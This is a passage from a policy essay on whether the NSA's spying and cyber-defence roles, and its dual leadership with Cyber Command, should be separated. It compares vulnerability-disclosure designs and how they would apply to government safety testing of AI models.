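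The defenders regained senior representation, but the agency did not restore the old separation between defence and spying. *FAQ*, an official NSA page (Pittore, 2019), described the directorate as one that "unifies" foreign intelligence and cyber defence. Neuberger wanted to use what the agency learned by spying on foreign hackers to warn companies and protect military suppliers. Defenders who wanted to disclose a flaw and agency hackers who wanted to keep it still answered to the same director.

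The agency is now reorganising again. In September, General Joshua Rudd told staff that five centres would replace the existing directorates, according to *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (Matishak, 2026). The centres cover China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence, and should be fully working by January. Matishak's sources expect the agency's elite hacking unit to go to global intelligence, which would again separate hackers from defenders within the agency. But Rudd wants to get intelligence to the battlefield faster, not to resolve the conflict of interest. The future of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, was still unclear.

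Current and former officials told Matishak that NSA21 had failed and had left the bureaucracy more confused. Their complaints are evidence against merging the two sides, but not evidence that a separate agency would disclose more flaws. Three directors have redrawn the boundary between the two sides in about ten years, which shows how easily an internal boundary can move.

### One officer for the NSA and Cyber Command

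The NSA's director also leads US Cyber Command, the military organisation that defends the Pentagon's networks and attacks enemy ones. The dual role began in 2010, when the new command moved into the NSA's premises to share its people and equipment. Officials meant the dual role to be temporary, according to the journalist Lisbeth Perez.

Giving the NSA and Cyber Command separate leaders would not separate exploiting from securing, because the NSA would still spy and defend, and Cyber Command would still attack and defend. Joint leadership gives one officer another reason to keep a flaw secret, since a flaw that lets the NSA read a foreign network may also let Cyber Command disable it. The two also share hacking tools. *Should Cyber Command and the NSA Have Separate Leadership?* (Di Pane, 2019), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, noted that sharing a tool means using it more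 often, which makes outsiders more likely to get hold of it.

The Review Group recommended separate leaders for the NSA and Cyber Command, pointing out that military doctrine does not normally put intelligence officers in charge of combat. The White House rejected this before it had received the final report. When the Obama administration later favoured a split, Senator John McCain and others resisted, and Congress used the defence act for 2017 to require that Cyber Command first have its own systems, tools and trained staff. President Trump tried and failed to end the shared leadership late in his first term. A review under President Biden found strong reasons to keep it.

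In 2025 the second Trump administration also dropped the idea of giving Cyber Command and the NSA separate leaders. Senior officials believed that dissolving the arrangement would take up to three years and rebuilding the organisations another three, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. In March 2026 the Senate confirmed Rudd to lead both by 71 votes to 29. The next month he told senators that holding both jobs let him make decisions "at the speed of war". In June a Senate committee rejected a separate military service for cyber operations but backed further study of Cyber Command's role and resources (Novelly, 2026, *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues*).

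Di Pane gave the best argument for one leader. If spies want to stay hidden in a foreign network and soldiers want to shut it down, one leader can decide immediately, while two might have to take the dispute to the White House. But that leader commands both groups that want to exploit the flaw, and nobody at the same level represents only the people the flaw endangers. Under Executive Order 14409, the same officer decides which American AI models need early government review.

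### Five designs compared

Full separation, the Review Group's approach, puts defenders and spies in different agencies. An internal wall keeps them in one agency but limits what each side can learn from the other. An interagency board with a civilian chair and secretariat decides whether to disclose a flaw, instead of the agency that found it. Independent review lets the agency decide but has inspectors examine its choices afterwards. Disclosure by default requires the agency to report every flaw unless it gets temporary permission to wait.

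No government has published enough data to rank these designs by results, so the entries below are judgements.

| Design | Incentive to disclose | Expertise | Speed | Trust of companies | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | Strong for defenders, unchanged for spies | Weak until the new agency hires or borrows experts | Fast for flaws the defenders find | Highest, if the law keeps reports from the spies | Clear for defenders; the spies' own finds stay hidden |
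| Internal wall | Mixed, because one director wants both results | Strong | Fast | Low, because outsiders cannot see the wall | Weak without outside inspectors |
| Board with a civilian chair | Better, if members without spying missions hold most votes | Depends on the board's own technical staff | Slow | Moderate | Good for the cases it receives |
| Review after the fact | Slightly better, because misconduct may come to light | Unchanged | No delay | Moderate, if inspectors publish findings | Strong, if inspectors can see everything |
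| Disclosure by default | Strong, because keeping a secret takes effort | Unchanged | Fast, except for disputed cases | High, if exceptions are rare | Strong, because a missed deadline is easy to spot |

An internal wall between an agency's hackers and its defenders requires no new agency, but a director can remove it, as happened at the NSA. A more durable version would let knowledge pass only from the hackers to the defenders. Defenders benefit from learning how the hackers break into systems, and this does no harm to the public. The conflict arises when a company's report or a tester's discovery reaches the hackers. This wall would keep most of the benefit of shared expertise, although the hackers could still hide their best discoveries from the defenders.

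Departments other than the NSA already vote in the VEP, so a civilian-led board would change the process less than it might seem. The failed PATCH Act would have had the Department of Homeland Security chair such a board. Moving the secretariat out of the NSA would end the agency's control of the paperwork, but the new secretariat would need engineers who could challenge the NSA's estimates. The process is also slow, because under the present timetable a disputed case can take 13 business days to reach the board, which normally meets once a month.

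Expiry dates on permission to keep a flaw secret can make a large difference even if reviewers are generous. Suppose they approve nine out of ten requests. With a yearly review, 90 of 100 flaws remain secret after the first year. If permission lasts 30 days and the approval rate stays the same, about 28 remain secret after twelve reviews (100 × 0.9^12). This assumes reviewers consider each request afresh. If they renew permission automatically, the expiry date has no effect.

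These designs work better together. Disclosure by default needs a body such as a board to grant exceptions, and inspectors to check that the agency reports every flaw it finds. Full separation needs some of the same oversight, because the spy agency would keep finding flaws after the defenders left.

### Applying the designs to AI tests

AI testing is easier to separate than the NSA's older defensive work. The government already has a civilian tester, CAISI, and the NSA's new role under the executive order is only months old. The designs would divide the work as follows:

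| Design | Who holds the test results? | May testers pass a weakness to the agency's hackers? | Who audits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | CAISI or another civilian body | No | Congress's audit office |
| Internal wall | The NSA's defensive staff | Only with written permission | The NSA's inspector general |
| Board with a civilian chair | The board's secretariat | Only after a vote | Congress |
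| Review after the fact | The NSA | Yes, if they record it | An independent inspector |
| Disclosure by default | The tester, who must send them to the developer | Only under an exception that expires | An inspector who grants no exceptions |

A civilian body such as CAISI, which gains nothing from an unfixed jailbreak, should hold the test results unless they reveal a classified method. Companies' trust also matters more in AI testing than with ordinary software. The NSA can buy a copy of Windows and study it without Microsoft's help, but the AI testing scheme is voluntary, so a developer that suspects the testers of spying can withhold its unreleased models.

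The objection to separation is that some tests need the NSA's knowledge of how real intrusions work. President Biden's 2024 memorandum dealt with this by giving unclassified tests to CAISI's predecessor and classified ones to the NSA. But the NSA could then keep a jailbreak secret by treating the whole test as classified. A better rule would let the agency classify its methods but require it to tell the developer how the model's safeguards failed. The agency could describe many AI weaknesses without revealing how a spy would use them.

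CAISI still has no statutory basis and is not ready to do all of this. Until Congress provides one, NSA specialists could help with its tests while CAISI keeps the records and deals with the developers.

The rule for handling a weakness in an AI model should depend on how the government got access to the model. If a company lends an unreleased model for a safety test, the NSA's hackers should not receive any weakness the testers find. Otherwise the company would be supplying attacks on its own customers. If the NSA itself finds a weakness in a foreign army's model, no company's trust is at stake, and a board could decide whether to keep the weakness secret.

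A ban on sending files would not be enough, because people remember what they have seen. Di Pane noted that many employees worked for both the NSA and Cyber Command, switching roles as needed. Dickie George, a former head of the NSA's defensive directorate, told CyberScoop that attack and defence used "the same people, the same techniques". A tester who found a jailbreak could join a hacking operation the next day. Testers would therefore need a waiting period before moving to the hacking side. With a six-month wait, most jailbreaks would probably stop working before the tester moved, but a well-hidden backdoor probably would not.

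An auditor checking the separation would need to know when testers found each weakness, when the developer was told, and whether the agency's hackers used it in between. Some of these records may already exist, since the government's unpublished framework reportedly requires logging everyone's access to a model under review. It would be difficult to find an independent auditor who can read them. The NSA's inspector general has access but is part of the agency, and the order gives no role to Congress's own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. The Review Group proposed a stronger Civil Liberties and Privacy Protection Board with authority over all foreign intelligence work, and such a board could do this if it hired people who understood AI.

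Developers could do some checking themselves. When the government reports a jailbreak of a model already on the market, the developer can search its records for earlier uses. It might find that someone used the jailbreak weeks before the report, but it could seldom prove that the user was an American agency.

A yearly audit would be too slow to protect anyone from a jailbreak that lasts a few weeks. It is useful because it deters staff, who know that an outsider will later compare the dates. To protect people immediately, the rule has to require testers to tell the developer within days.

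### The case for keeping the roles together

People who break into systems know what other intruders will look for. Hayden said that in computer networks, defence, espionage and attack were technically "all the same thing". An agency that watches foreign hackers can also learn which flaws they are using and tell defenders what to fix first. That was the main idea behind the 2019 directorate. Its disclosure of a serious Windows flaw in January 2020 suggests that a combined agency can put defence first.

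However, defenders can learn about attacks from people outside their own agency. The Review Group said that sharing between the two sides "could and must occur" after a split. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, neither of which has a spying mission, have both found ways around leading models' safeguards. The argument that defenders need attackers' expertise is strongest for judging whether a model could get into a well-defended military network, and much weaker for ordinary jailbreaks, which outside researchers find regularly.

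Talent is also scarce, and two agencies might have to compete for the same people. Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, said in a talk that half of the government's national security workers are over 50, only 10 per cent are under 30, and 13.5 per cent could retire immediately (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). Training replacements takes years. Di Pane cited an Army commander's testimony that the average cyber operator can spend half of a six-year enlistment in training.

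The shortage of skilled people is a serious objection to splitting the whole NSA, but a weaker one for AI testing, which needs far fewer people. The government also partly caused the shortage. The NSA shed about 2,000 people in 2025 under pressure to shrink, according to Nextgov's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025). A shortage can also hurt defenders inside a combined agency, because the director may assign skilled people to the mission that produces more visible results.

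The strongest argument against separation is the one Ian Levy made for Britain, that defenders who leave a spy agency may never hear about the flaws it keeps. Inside the agency they can at least argue for disclosure, though they may not win. The NSA kept EternalBlue for more than five years while its defensive directorate was part of the same organisation, and nobody outside knows whether the defenders had a real say. Dual EC is stronger evidence against Levy's argument, because the NSA's advice on a defensive standard probably served its spies.

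The record therefore supports keeping experts in contact more than keeping them under one director. If the defenders moved to a separate agency, they would need a legal right to see the vulnerabilities that the spies keep secret, and inspectors would have to check that the spies complied. Without that right, the public could trust the defenders more after a split, but the defenders could know about fewer vulnerabilities.

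### What separation cannot fix

A president could secretly order a separate defensive agency to keep quiet about a flaw. Its staff would have no spying mission, but they would still have to obey lawful orders and protect classified information. The agency the Review Group proposed would have been especially exposed to such pressure, because the Secretary of Defense could have given instructions to both it and the spying agency. A law could require any such order to be written down and reported to Congress within a fixed time. That would not prevent every abuse, but more people would know about the order.

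Purchased exploits would also remain a problem. If a broker sells the NSA a flaw on condition that it stays secret, moving the defenders to another agency does not change the contract. The same would be true of a jailbreak, or of the trigger for a backdoor in a foreign model. Congress could forbid agencies to buy a weakness without the right to disclose it, but sellers would then charge more or sell to other governments, and the agencies would lose some intelligence. Separate testing also would not stop the NSA from studying a model after its release, when it can pay for access like any other customer.

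Finally, an independent agency can be too weak to do its job. CISA, which defends civilian networks, lost around 1,000 employees during Trump's second term (Starks, 2026, *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce*). In September 2026 it was trying to hire hundreds of people even though its latest budget plan called for further cuts. House Democrats introduced a bill that would require CISA to assess whether it still had the staff and skills it needed, including for AI risks.

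An agency that only secures systems may have the right incentives but too few engineers to test a model, challenge the NSA's claims or help hospitals install a patch. When the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate opened in 2019, Thomas Bossert, a former homeland security adviser to Trump, wished the country could combine it with CISA, the Department of Homeland Security's cyber agency. If the government had moved the directorate into CISA, its staff would have joined an agency that lost around 1,000 people several years later.
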